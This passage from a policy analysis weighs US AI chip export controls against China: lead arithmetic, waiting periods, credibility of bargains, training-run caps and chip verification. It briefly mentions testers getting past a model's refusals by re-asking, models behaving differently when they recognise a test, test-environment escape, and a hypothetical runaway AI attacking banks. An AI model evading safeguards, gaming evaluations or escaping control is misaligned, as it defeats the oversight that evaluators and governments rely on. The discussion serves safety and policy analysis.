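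If an American company finishes such a model and waits 90 days while a Chinese rival 93 days behind continues at full speed, the rival will be three days behind when the wait ends, and a second wait would put it ahead. The eight-month lead McGuire gives would allow two waits of 90 days or four of 60. An 18-month lead would allow six waits of 90 days or nine of 60.

This arithmetic is too pessimistic because it assumes that each day of waiting shortens the lead by a full day. The company's staff would continue their research with older models while they waited. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the delay with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly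 all office work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are very uncertain. If they are about right, a three-month lead would be longer than the first delay but shorter than the second.

The example also treats the lead as a fixed amount that American companies use up, but controls that keep slowing Chinese developers would add to it. If a chip shortage limited Chinese developers to ten months' progress in a year, the United States would gain two months a year, enough for one 60-day wait every year without shrinking its lead. This is the best argument for the controls as a safety measure, but it depends on how much they slow Chinese developers, which nobody has yet measured.

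Finally, the example has only one American company in it. A firm that is 18 months ahead of China may be only a few weeks ahead of an American competitor, and will still be under pressure to hurry. Scientific American quoted someone who doubted that a slowdown was possible, even leaving China aside, because "Elon Musk would never slow down." A national lead therefore helps safety only if something makes all the American companies wait together. Amodei wants a law for this reason. The controls alone could lengthen the lead without making any company more careful.

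Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than any lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would have American companies proceed only if that failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause and would seek co-operation with China while "holding the line on export controls". Both think a lead would give some time to make AI safer, but they disagree about whether it could ever be enough.

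### Whether American companies have waited

Anthropic has shown some restraint. It declined to release Mythos to the public in April because the model was so good at finding software flaws. In November it adopted a 14-day version of its proposed waiting period as an experiment and delayed the start of a large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that keeping up the 14-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks. He thinks the training delay would push back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

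Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and Scientific American reported that sceptics see the company's warnings as business strategy.

The lead over China also seems a poor explanation for this restraint. AISI's measurements suggest that the gap in hacking ability was wider in 2025 than in 2026, yet Anthropic took its most public steps to slow down in 2026. Amodei attributes them to his alarm at an accident and at the speed of progress, so fear seems to have mattered more than the lead. The lead may still have made the decisions easier, but a frightened company could also slow down with a short lead.

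A lead can also give defenders time to repair software before criminals obtain equally capable open models, which AISI calls "preparation time". While the most capable models remain closed, their makers can give defenders access first, as in the Firefox repairs made with Mythos. There is better evidence for this benefit than for the first, and it does not require any developer to be patient.

The time is short, however. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that freely available models had come too close to the frontier for withholding a frontier model to achieve much. In October, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. Another few months of lead would help defenders here if they used the time to get fixes installed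 as well as written.

### Whether scarcity makes Chinese developers less careful

The controls could also make AI more dangerous if developers short of chips do less safety work to catch up. Chinese models do have weak safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and hazardous biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models and would help develop cyberattacks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused the British testers' requests, but they got round this by asking again.

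A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain all this, because basic testing is cheap. At advertised prices, one attempt by V4-Pro at AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost $1.19, so ten attempts cost about $12. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests costs more, but probably very little compared with building the model. Safety work mainly takes skilled staff and time, and a developer in second place would feel pressure to save both with or without export controls.

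CAISI's results also suggest that companies facing the same restrictions make different choices. GLM-5.2 appeared harder to trick into misbehaviour than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested. Ergo would be a good comparison because it comes from Amazon, which does not face the restrictions. If Ergo's safeguards were as weak as those of Chinese models, openness would explain the weakness better than a shortage of chips. The controls may still contribute indirectly, by encouraging Chinese companies to publish their weights.

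The evidence on testing is more favourable to China. Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks show that Chinese researchers can and want to do this work under the controls. But the lab is a state-backed institute, and Singer, who cites its tests as a sign of progress, does not claim that they delayed any company's release. The most informative evidence would be a Chinese developer withholding a model because of its test results, as Anthropic did with Mythos. That would show that a company short of chips and behind its rivals can still be willing to delay a release.

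## Whether either government's promises would be believed

If a Chinese company held back a model because of its test results, officials in Washington would mostly have to take Beijing's word for it. If Beijing had agreed to this in return for chips, it would have to trust Washington to keep sending them. A promise is credible when a government would be worse off breaking it than keeping it. That may be because the other side would stop supplying something it wants, or because a law, a treaty or a powerful lobby makes the promise hard to break. American chip policy has few such restraints and changes often, whatever China does. Chinese promises about technology are usually hard for outsiders to check.

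### What American reversals have taught Beijing

The Chinese companies that bought H20s in 2024 were following American rules, but the Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025 anyway. Researchers at Fudan University report that Nvidia could not deliver about $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and faced losses of up to $8 billion the next quarter.

Washington allowed H20 sales again about three months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Within weeks China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible back doors in the H20, and Chinese officials began discouraging companies from buying it. Chinese buyers had already lost their supply once and had now heard a US official describe new sales as a way to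 make them dependent, so they had good reason to keep their orders small.

Washington was more consistent about the H200, and the November rule left the chip's licensing policy in place. But a Chinese developer that rented chips in Malaysia because it could not get enough at home now depends on its data centre getting an American licence by February.

American restrictions have not been very durable either. The rule extending controls to affiliates of listed Chinese firms lasted 42 days before the administration suspended it to save a summit. Beijing therefore has reason to doubt American threats as well as permissions. This is a problem for McGuire's plan, which requires Chinese leaders to believe that the controls will hold.

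Most of these changes needed only a decision by the president or by officials who answer to him. AsiaOne reported that after the Shenzhen summit Bessent played down his differences with Lutnick over chips, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". Those instructions may depend on who is advising the president. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump telephoned Huang twice during his brief absence as Nvidia's chief executive, a job he has since resumed, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return. A Chinese official planning five years of data centres has to guess who the president and the president's advisers will be in the third year.

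The Iran nuclear deal gives Chinese diplomats another reason to doubt American promises, because China was a party to it. International inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits when Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Before agreeing to close its best models in return for chips, China would want to know what would stop the United States from withdrawing even if China complied.

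### Congress and the next president

Congress is close to taking some of these decisions away from the president. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed for the first time a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The bills would become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. The measures were likely to become law but not certain to, because leaders had not released the final text as of 4 December.

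The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give those companies' governments 150 days to align their own controls.

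Beijing has watched these bills advance since the summer. In July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that the Republican senator Jim Banks had added his bill to the Senate's version of the defence package. Two days later, Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) described China's protest against all three measures.

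The support comes from both parties. Scott told the committee on 3 December that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed Huang and his friends in the administration for putting profit ahead of security. Democrats had already pressed Trump on chips during Xi's September visit, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December, just after the Miami summit. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that, when the November rule came out, people in Washington were predicting intense congressional oversight, so Congress may be influencing chip policy even before it passes anything.

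Nvidia used to restrain Congress. In 2025, with White House support, the company successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. At the December hearing Banks complained that Huang was now claiming to support a bill that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing. Nvidia also has less reason than it did to fight to keep the Chinese market open. The Fudan researchers cite figures showing that China's share of its revenue fell from more than 20% to about 5%, and Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China.

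If Congress passes the 18-month ban this month, no president could offer Blackwell chips to China before the middle of 2028, a few months before the next presidential election. Trump could veto the defence bill, but Congress overrode his veto of an earlier one in January 2021. He cannot run again, so a new president would take office about 25 months after a bargain made in Miami and could cancel whatever the Commerce Department had granted by regulation.

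A statute would also help American negotiators by making a threat to keep the controls it covers more believable, since the administration could no longer drop them quickly under pressure. Congress could make an offer of chips more believable too, by writing deliveries and their conditions into law. None of the three bills does that, and a senator who wants to block chip exports to China is unlikely to propose it.

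### The H200 as a test of easing

Washington has already tried loosening the controls on one valuable chip, the H200, and by May had approved sales of up to about 750,000 of them. In November Bessent told CNBC that he saw "a paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips, and added that the Chinese were probably many years behind.

Orders were not really scarce. Phillips-Robins and Tan had reported that Chinese companies wanted more than 2 million H200s. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports, even though technology firms wanted the chips.

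Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $27,000 a chip, the price in press reports around the start of the year, that would be roughly 89,000 H200s, or 12% of the permitted maximum. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company had stopped shipping the products and had no current plans to resume.

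The American tariff and laboratory testing may be one reason for the weak trade. The Fudan researchers say Beijing could see accepting these terms as letting Washington profit from China's data centres and set the rules of the supply chain. That may explain some of the reluctance, but it does not explain the Hong Kong stockpile very well. If those chips travelled by the legal route, they had already gone through the testing and the tariff, and Beijing still kept them out.

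The Chinese fear of hidden back doors has become easier to justify. Warren told the December hearing that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged", and the Chip Security Act would require a version of this. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can track processors for American government audits. But location tracking does not let anyone read a chip's data or switch it off. Beijing also let its big internet companies install thousands of H200s, which it would hardly have done if it thought the chips were sabotaged, though it may have accepted the risk for a small number of chips.

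China's wish for self-reliance best explains the H200's poor reception there, and Reuters gives this reason as well. Beijing appears to be rationing H200s, letting in enough to relieve the worst shortages but too few to take most of Huawei's customers. But American unreliability is part of why China wants self-reliance, since the H20 ban had recently shown its planners that foreign supply was risky. The H200's poor reception therefore partly reflects Beijing's low trust that Washington will keep selling.

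Washington received no safety commitment from Beijing in return for the chips. The January rule sets conditions for Chinese buyers but none for the Chinese government. The United States gets tariff revenue, and Nvidia got some sales. Four months after the rule, the two governments agreed to start an AI dialogue, but neither described this as an exchange for the chips. Dan Wang, China director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, counts the easing of the technology embargo among China's gains and says the United States has gained nothing strategically, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

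The case suggests that the Chinese government wants the H200 less than Chinese companies do, so Mallaby's bargain would need a chip, or a machine, that Beijing itself wanted. The case cannot show whether China would accept safety measures in exchange for chips, because Washington never asked it to.

### China's record: the 2015 pledge and the unanswered call

During Xi's state visit in September 2015, the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help their own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments. Kimmel calls the pledge "short-lived and unenforceable".

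Xi had a reason to make the pledge, since the Obama administration had been preparing sanctions on Chinese companies in the weeks before he arrived. Security firms then recorded fewer Chinese break-ins at American companies. The pledge probably does not explain the whole decline, because it had begun the year before and the Chinese armed forces were reorganising their hacking units at the time. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers, and officials said that China had broken its pledge, which China denied.

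The pledge was hard to enforce. Investigators can take months to work out who broke into a network, and the pledge also required them to show that the thief meant to help a company compete. Kimmel points out that neither government trusts the other to judge intent. The agreement also did not specify a penalty. By 2018 the United States was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods for many other reasons, so China probably expected punishment whether or not its hackers complied. Chinese officials had never found the American distinction between commercial and government spying very convincing, especially after documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's network.

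The current dispute over distillation raises the same difficulty. American agencies say the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but that judgment would not settle a treaty dispute. A promise not to knowingly supply terrorists with AI models would be equally hard to enforce. A promise not to publish a certain kind of model would be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to prove what an official knew.

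In the second case, on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The Chinese defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. Some Chinese officials have also objected to crisis lines in general, comparing them to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed.

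Strictly speaking, China did not break a promise, since the telephone line did not oblige it to answer. Kimmel fears that the same thing could happen with a hotline for AI incidents. The comparison is useful, but Austin wanted to discuss an American action that Beijing was condemning, whereas a warning that a runaway AI system was attacking Chinese banks would help the government that received it. The greater risk for the incident channel is that nobody calls. If a laboratory in either country lost control of a model, its government would be tempted to wait a few hours in the hope of fixing the problem quietly, and the other side would have trouble proving the delay afterwards.

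### Rare earths for a pause in restrictions

The two governments keep some bargains over export controls, at least partly. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets of cars, aircraft and weapons. At talks in Geneva in May it agreed to relax its countermeasures, and both sides cut their tariffs. Within weeks the United States complained that the licences were slow, while China objected to new American guidance warning companies worldwide against using Huawei's AI chips. The United States then stopped sales of chip-design software and aircraft-engine parts to China. Negotiators met in London in June, and by early July Chinese companies could buy the software again. China reportedly limited its new rare-earth licences to six months so it could tighten supply again if the deal failed.

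They made a similar exchange that autumn, when Washington suspended its affiliates rule and China suspended its broader rare-earth controls, and they extended the truce in September 2026. This episode shows that some national security controls are negotiable, although American officials often say otherwise. But the two governments mostly gave up rules they had only just introduced, and the United States did not offer its limits on the best chips.

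Neither side has fully kept the bargain. Rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated, AsiaOne reported in November, and China is on track to meet its 2026 promise on soybeans but has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it promised to buy. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official who now works at a think tank in Beijing, told Reuters that China had learned to fulfil its promises "step by step" rather than all at once. Holding something back lets it respond if Washington changes its policy.

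The truce has nevertheless lasted, probably because both governments can see what they are getting each month and can retaliate within days.

### A staged sale in numbers

Shen's description of Chinese practice resembles a staged sale of chips. A small model can show when such a sale would give China a reason to keep a safety commitment. Suppose that each year the United States delivers chips worth *v* to China, net of what China pays for them. Keeping its commitment costs China *c*, for example in customers lost by not publishing the weights of its best models. If American officials observe a breach, deliveries stop for good. China values a gain next year slightly less than the same gain now, and the discount factor *d* is the value today of one unit that arrives in a year.

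If China always complies, it gains *v − c* every year, worth *(v − c)/(1 − d)* in today's terms. If it breaks the agreement this year, it keeps this year's chips and avoids *c*, so it gains *v* once and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good when *(v − c)/(1 − d)* is at least *v*, which simplifies to *dv ≥ c*. Next year's chips, in today's terms, must therefore be worth at least what China saves by cheating now. With *c* = 6 and *d* = 0.9, each year's chips must be worth at least 6.7.

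Suppose that Washington may stop deliveries anyway, with probability *p* each year, because of an election, a new law or a change of mind. China can then count on next year's chips only with probability *1 − p*, so the condition becomes *d(1 − p)v ≥ c*. If *p* is 0.5, the chips must be worth at least 13.3, twice what a reliable American government would have to offer for the same commitment. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but China would be unwise to treat *p* as zero after the H20. Having to offer more also matters to Washington, because chips worth more to Chinese developers are usually more dangerous to supply.

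Delivering all the chips at once would not give China a lasting reason to comply, whatever the size of the shipment. If the United States sent ten years' worth in the first year, China would have no future deliveries to lose, and cheating would still save it 6 a year. A known end date causes a related problem. China would have no reason to comply after the last delivery, so a careful American government would not make that delivery. The one before it would then become the last, and the same reasoning would apply. An open-ended arrangement avoids this, but an American president who must leave office in January 2029 cannot easily promise one.

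The model has assumed so far that the United States notices every breach. If it notices a continuing breach only with some probability each year, China can expect to go on receiving chips for a while after it starts cheating. The chips then have to be worth more to make honesty pay:

| Chance each year that a breach is noticed | Washington never stops without cause | Washington has an even chance of stopping anyway |
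|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 7.3 | 20.7 |
| 10% | 12.7 | 79.3 |

In this example, either poor detection or an unreliable American government is manageable alone. With both, China would expect to lose the chips for some other reason long before anyone caught it cheating, so the United States would have to make an absurdly large offer of chips to deter it.

Detecting a breach does little good if Washington does not punish it. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications manufacturer that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. The ban nearly put ZTE out of business. Trump intervened after speaking with Xi, and the department lifted the ban in July in return for a fine and new managers. A Chinese company that broke a deal on AI models might expect similar leniency, particularly if Beijing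 could threaten to withhold rare earths.

Shorter stages help. If deliveries came every month, with the same yearly cost to China and the same even chance that Washington would stop within a year, the chips would need to be worth only about 6.4 a year instead of 13.3, because China would never have more than a month's cost at risk. But this works only if American officials can tell within a month whether China has complied. They could tell whether China had published a model's weights, but probably not whether it had tested models carefully or avoided a secret training run.

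The discount factor may also be too high. Leaders who believed that AI would settle the balance of power within two years would care much less about deliveries after that. If *d* were 0.5, the chips would have to be worth 12 a year even if Washington always kept its promises and noticed every violation.

The H200 probably fails the test at any of these figures, because a government that keeps 600,000 of them out of the country does not seem to value getting more of them highly. Chipmaking machines are probably worth more to Beijing, but they too would be delivered all at once. Servicing is easier to divide into stages. The machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, and the negotiators on the MATCH Act replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted tools with a requirement for American permission. Washington could grant that permission for a few months at a time and stop renewing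 it after a breach. But granting it would help Chinese factories make more chips, which Congress wrote the law to prevent.

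## Which agreements would require easing the controls

Easing chip controls in exchange for an agreement is worth the difficulties only if the agreement requires a significant concession from Beijing, and most of the agreements under discussion do not. The table lists six kinds, starting with those that depend least on computing power.

| Agreement | What each side would give up | What the other side would need to check | Effect of the chip controls |
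|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Secrecy about its own accidents | Whether warnings arrive, and how soon | None |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some technical know-how | Very little | None |
| Joint work on biological and cyber misuse | Some knowledge of threats and software flaws | Whether the other side acts on what it learns | Almost none |
| Security or release rules for open-weight models | China its main way of reaching foreign users, the US much less | Whether weights appear online | Raise the price |
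| A cap on the size of training runs | The largest planned models | Every large cluster of chips | Little at first, more as the cap rises |
| Limits on total compute, or a joint pause | The US further growth, China its chance to catch up | Nearly every advanced chip | Block it unless the US eases them |

### Agreements that need no chips

The two governments agreed on the incident channel with chips off the agenda, and the details still to be settled don't involve chips. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before anyone negotiates detailed rules, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Xiao Qian warned in May that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, according to *China-US launch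 AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. That risk gives even a government that would rather hide its accidents a reason to report some of them.

An exchange of testing methods needs no chips either. Sheehan told the same Brookings audience that the two sides could compare ways of testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and of building test environments that models cannot escape. Finding the right people to send is difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes a gap in both governments between the people who know how to test frontier models and those with the authority to act on the results. CAISI knows the most about testing on the American side but cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In June an executive order invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models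 before release, mainly to test their hacking ability. The benchmark for those tests is classified, so American officials could not show it to Chinese ones.

Asia Society expects chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to be the easiest subject for joint work on misuse, because neither government wants third parties to learn how to make them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. It also helped the company build filters, and other developers are learning the method. China's safety framework lists the same kinds of weapons.

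Cooperation on hacking is harder because each government hacks the other. The relevant shortage is of access to models, not chips. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets outside organisations use Mythos to repair their software. MacCarthy and Schonander noted in their Brookings article that by July it had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Amodei had turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Washington and Anthropic could admit Chinese organisations without selling China any chips, though MacCarthy and Schonander think the idea too contentious even to put on the agenda.

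### Open-weight models

The controls begin to matter with rules for open-weight models, at least when the rules limit publication. Security rules, such as those for protecting unreleased weights from theft, are in each country's interest anyway. Neither country would let the other inspect its defences, so each would mostly have to trust the other to comply. A promise not to publish is much easier to check, but China would give up more by making it.

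Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's focus on cheap open-weight models largely to constraints that American export controls created. The controls would also make it harder for Chinese companies to comply with a rule against releasing their best models openly. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, a ratio within the range of 9:1 to 12:1 that Phillips-Robins and Tan think likely. Chinese companies use 5 units to train models and 5 to serve customers at home, while foreign users run the open models on their own hardware. If the companies had to close their best models and wanted to keep those foreign users, they might need another 3 units. Under the controls, they would have to take most or all of that from training, leaving as little as 2 units. With free access to chips, they could buy the extra compute.

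Washington could therefore compensate China with 3 units of chips, far fewer than China would need to match American compute. It could also offer something else, such as a rule that binds American developers equally. The controls make this agreement harder to reach but don't rule it out. China's other objections to rules on open models would remain.

### A cap on the size of training runs

Proposals for a cap usually limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them cap a single training run, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it does useful work a third of the time, a three-month run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 4,000 chips. A run of 10²⁷ takes about 400,000, or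 a seventh of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has.

In the invented example, a cap of 5 units per run would bind both countries, since each has enough compute to exceed it. Nobody would need to transfer any chips. The United States could do 20 such runs at once and China 2, so American companies could try many more designs and still have more compute left for customers. But they could not train a model with a run too large for China to do. If the cap held for long, the two countries' best models would probably become more alike.

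Under an agreement to cap the computing power used in a single training run, Washington would give up part of the advantage that the controls protect. It would not have to change the controls, because the cap would not limit a country's total computing power. According to IFP (2025), an American think tank, the controls have been meant since Trump's first term to keep the largest possible US lead in that total.

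A cap would also need to cover post-training, since Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 without training a new base model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a separate post-training ceiling of 10²³ operations, which about 40 H100s could reach in three months. Its draft treaty would require monitoring of groups of as few as 16 H100s. Enforcing a limit that low would mean monitoring university laboratories as well as giant data centres.

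### Limits on the whole stock of chips

Limits on total compute have very different consequences for the two countries, depending on how negotiators write them:

| Rule | United States | China | Chips that change hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run above 5 units | 20 runs at once | 2 runs at once | None |
| Freeze both stocks | 100 units | 10 units | None |
| No more than 8 units for training in each country | 8 for training, 92 for customers | 8 for training, 2 for customers | None, but China would ask for some |
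| Equal stocks through a transfer | 55 units | 55 units | 45 units go to China |
| Equal stocks through retirement | 10 units | 10 units | None, but the US retires 90 units |

A freeze would lock in by treaty the United States' present ten-to-one lead over China in AI computing power. China would have to stop importing chips and stop Huawei from making more, giving up its main hope of escaping the controls. Equal stocks would remove China's objection, but no American government would hand over 45% of the country's AI computing power or switch off 90% of it.

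Lifting the controls would not produce equal stocks of chips either. Kyle Chan testified to the House committee on competition with China that Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion this year alone (Chan 2026). With open access to Nvidia's chips, China's stock would grow as fast as its companies could pay for them, which would still be much more slowly than the American stock. So a treaty that promised equal stocks would require the United States to limit its own buildup as well as export chips to China.

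An equal limit on training is more promising, because the United States could keep its chips and use most of them for customers. China would have only 2 units left for its own customers and would surely ask for more. Washington could offer chips that run models but cannot train them. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh calls for public money for equipment that would restrict a data centre to running models from an approved list. He wants it so that AI companies can keep earning during a pause, but it could also make exports to China less risky. The equipment would first have to work, and Marsh is asking for prototypes.

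A joint pause in frontier training raises the same problem as a freeze if American companies can keep buying chips during it. China would want Washington either to stop data-centre construction too or to let Chinese companies build up their own stock of chips.

Washington can agree to limits on what developers do with compute and still keep its export controls. But negotiating limits on how much compute a country has would immediately open the controls to negotiation, because they are already a limit on China's total that Washington imposed alone.

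### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for including China in compute limits is Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040* (July 2026). In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay AI far more capable than any human from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the mechanism. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that both can inspect. They set a ceiling on model capabilities and raise it together.

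Under this plan, Chinese developers could reach the ceiling, and the resulting models would be available worldwide. China would then have close to equal models without having equal chips. The plan also limits compute growth to one doubling a year, with allowances that countries can trade, according to the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed in Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In the invented example, three years of doubling would give the United States 800 units and China 80. The ratio would change only if China bought some of the American allowance, which would require Washington to allow the chips to be exported.

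Plan A would keep much of the export control system but put it under joint management. Chip companies would still sell only to licensed customers, and Chinese auditors would help check that they did. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include export controls on AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a shared list of restricted countries and licences from an international authority. China would then help run a system that now mainly targets it. The United States would have to repeal the rules aimed at China, though it could keep those that stop chips from reaching countries outside the agreement.

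Marsh, who worked with the project, writes that opinions there vary on what Washington should do with the controls in the meantime. A larger American advantage gives China more reason to seek a deal but may give the United States less reason to accept one. Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate a 5 to 20% chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A.

### Would a government that is behind accept a limit?

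Supporters of compute limits usually answer the charge that the limits would lock in the American lead by saying that negotiators can write them to loosen over time. Plan A, for example, raises the ceiling on a schedule. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would gain from the deal because it is losing the AI race, and an enforced tie is better than a loss.

Suppose, in the invented example, that the cap on a training run starts at 5 units and doubles every year. Two years after signing, it is 20 units, twice China's original stock. If China's compute has also doubled every year, it has 40 units, enough for two runs at the cap. If the controls have kept China to 15 units, it cannot do even one run at the cap, and only American companies benefit from the increase. A Chinese negotiator would foresee this and ask at the outset for a promise of future chips. A rising cap would therefore bring the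 controls into the negotiation, though a fixed cap might not.

Others reply that a trailing government has no reason to accept any limit, whatever the schedule. Kimmel calls scenarios such as Plan A "wide-eyed". He thinks the closest parallel to China's position on AI is its nuclear policy, where China appears to be racing for parity rather than negotiating from behind. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that a plan must explain why each country would keep its word as technology, leaders and relative power change.

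This reply is convincing about a freeze, which would end China's effort to catch up and offer it nothing in return, but less convincing about a cap that Chinese developers can already reach. Chinese leaders might also prefer to stop at a ten-to-one gap in compute if they expected it to grow to twenty-to-one. They might also accept a limit because they feared losing control of AI themselves, in which case being behind would matter less.

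Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first, without waiting for a bargain, and then invite China to match it. He told Lawfare in August that he partly regretted a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. Distillation gives his claim some support, but Chinese developers would still close part of the gap while American ones waited.

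### Counting chips that someone has hidden

A limit on single runs may not require transferring chips, but the two governments would still have to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: checking known data centres, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that have been hidden. They think the first two are feasible, partly because few companies make advanced chips and the memory they use.

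Hidden chips are much harder to find at smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a small building, so satellite images usually reveal it. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. If the owner is trying to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

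At a third of full speed, 100,000 hidden H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is enough for 26 training runs of 10²⁵ operations each, but only about a quarter of a run of 10²⁷. A higher cap on training runs is therefore easier to enforce but forbids less. Training one model on chips spread across many locations is a smaller worry. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run of this kind has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips rather than home computers.

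Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Public data do not yet account for that many. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips sold worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million, or 5%, to remain unaccounted for after further work. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Plan A puts a secret Chinese project's chance of success below 10% and concludes that the project would not be worth trying. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog objected that China would gain from slowing the United States even if the secret project failed.

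The chip controls make it harder to count chips in China because they create a reason to hide them. Estimates of smuggling vary so widely that inspectors who found half a million chips would not know whether they had found nearly all of them. Gregory Allen, a technology policy specialist, told a House committee in 2025 that dealers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection to deceive inspectors. Rented chips pose a different problem, because a Chinese company may be using a cluster in Malaysia under another firm's name.

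A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would be admitting that it had helped to break American law, and it might be put on the Entity List. An agreement would probably have to promise such companies that they could keep the chips and would not be punished. This would ease the controls, and even a cap on training runs might require it. Members of Congress who want to punish smugglers would call it a reward for smuggling.

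The controls help with verification in some ways. The November rule on remote access requires exporters to find out whom a data centre serves, and inspectors would need those records. The controls have also kept China's stock of chips smaller than it would otherwise be. But they encourage China to build its own supply chain, and foreign inspectors would find it harder to get into Chinese chip factories than to track shipments from Taiwan. For this reason, Marsh wants Washington to start planning a deal soon.

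### Chips that report their location

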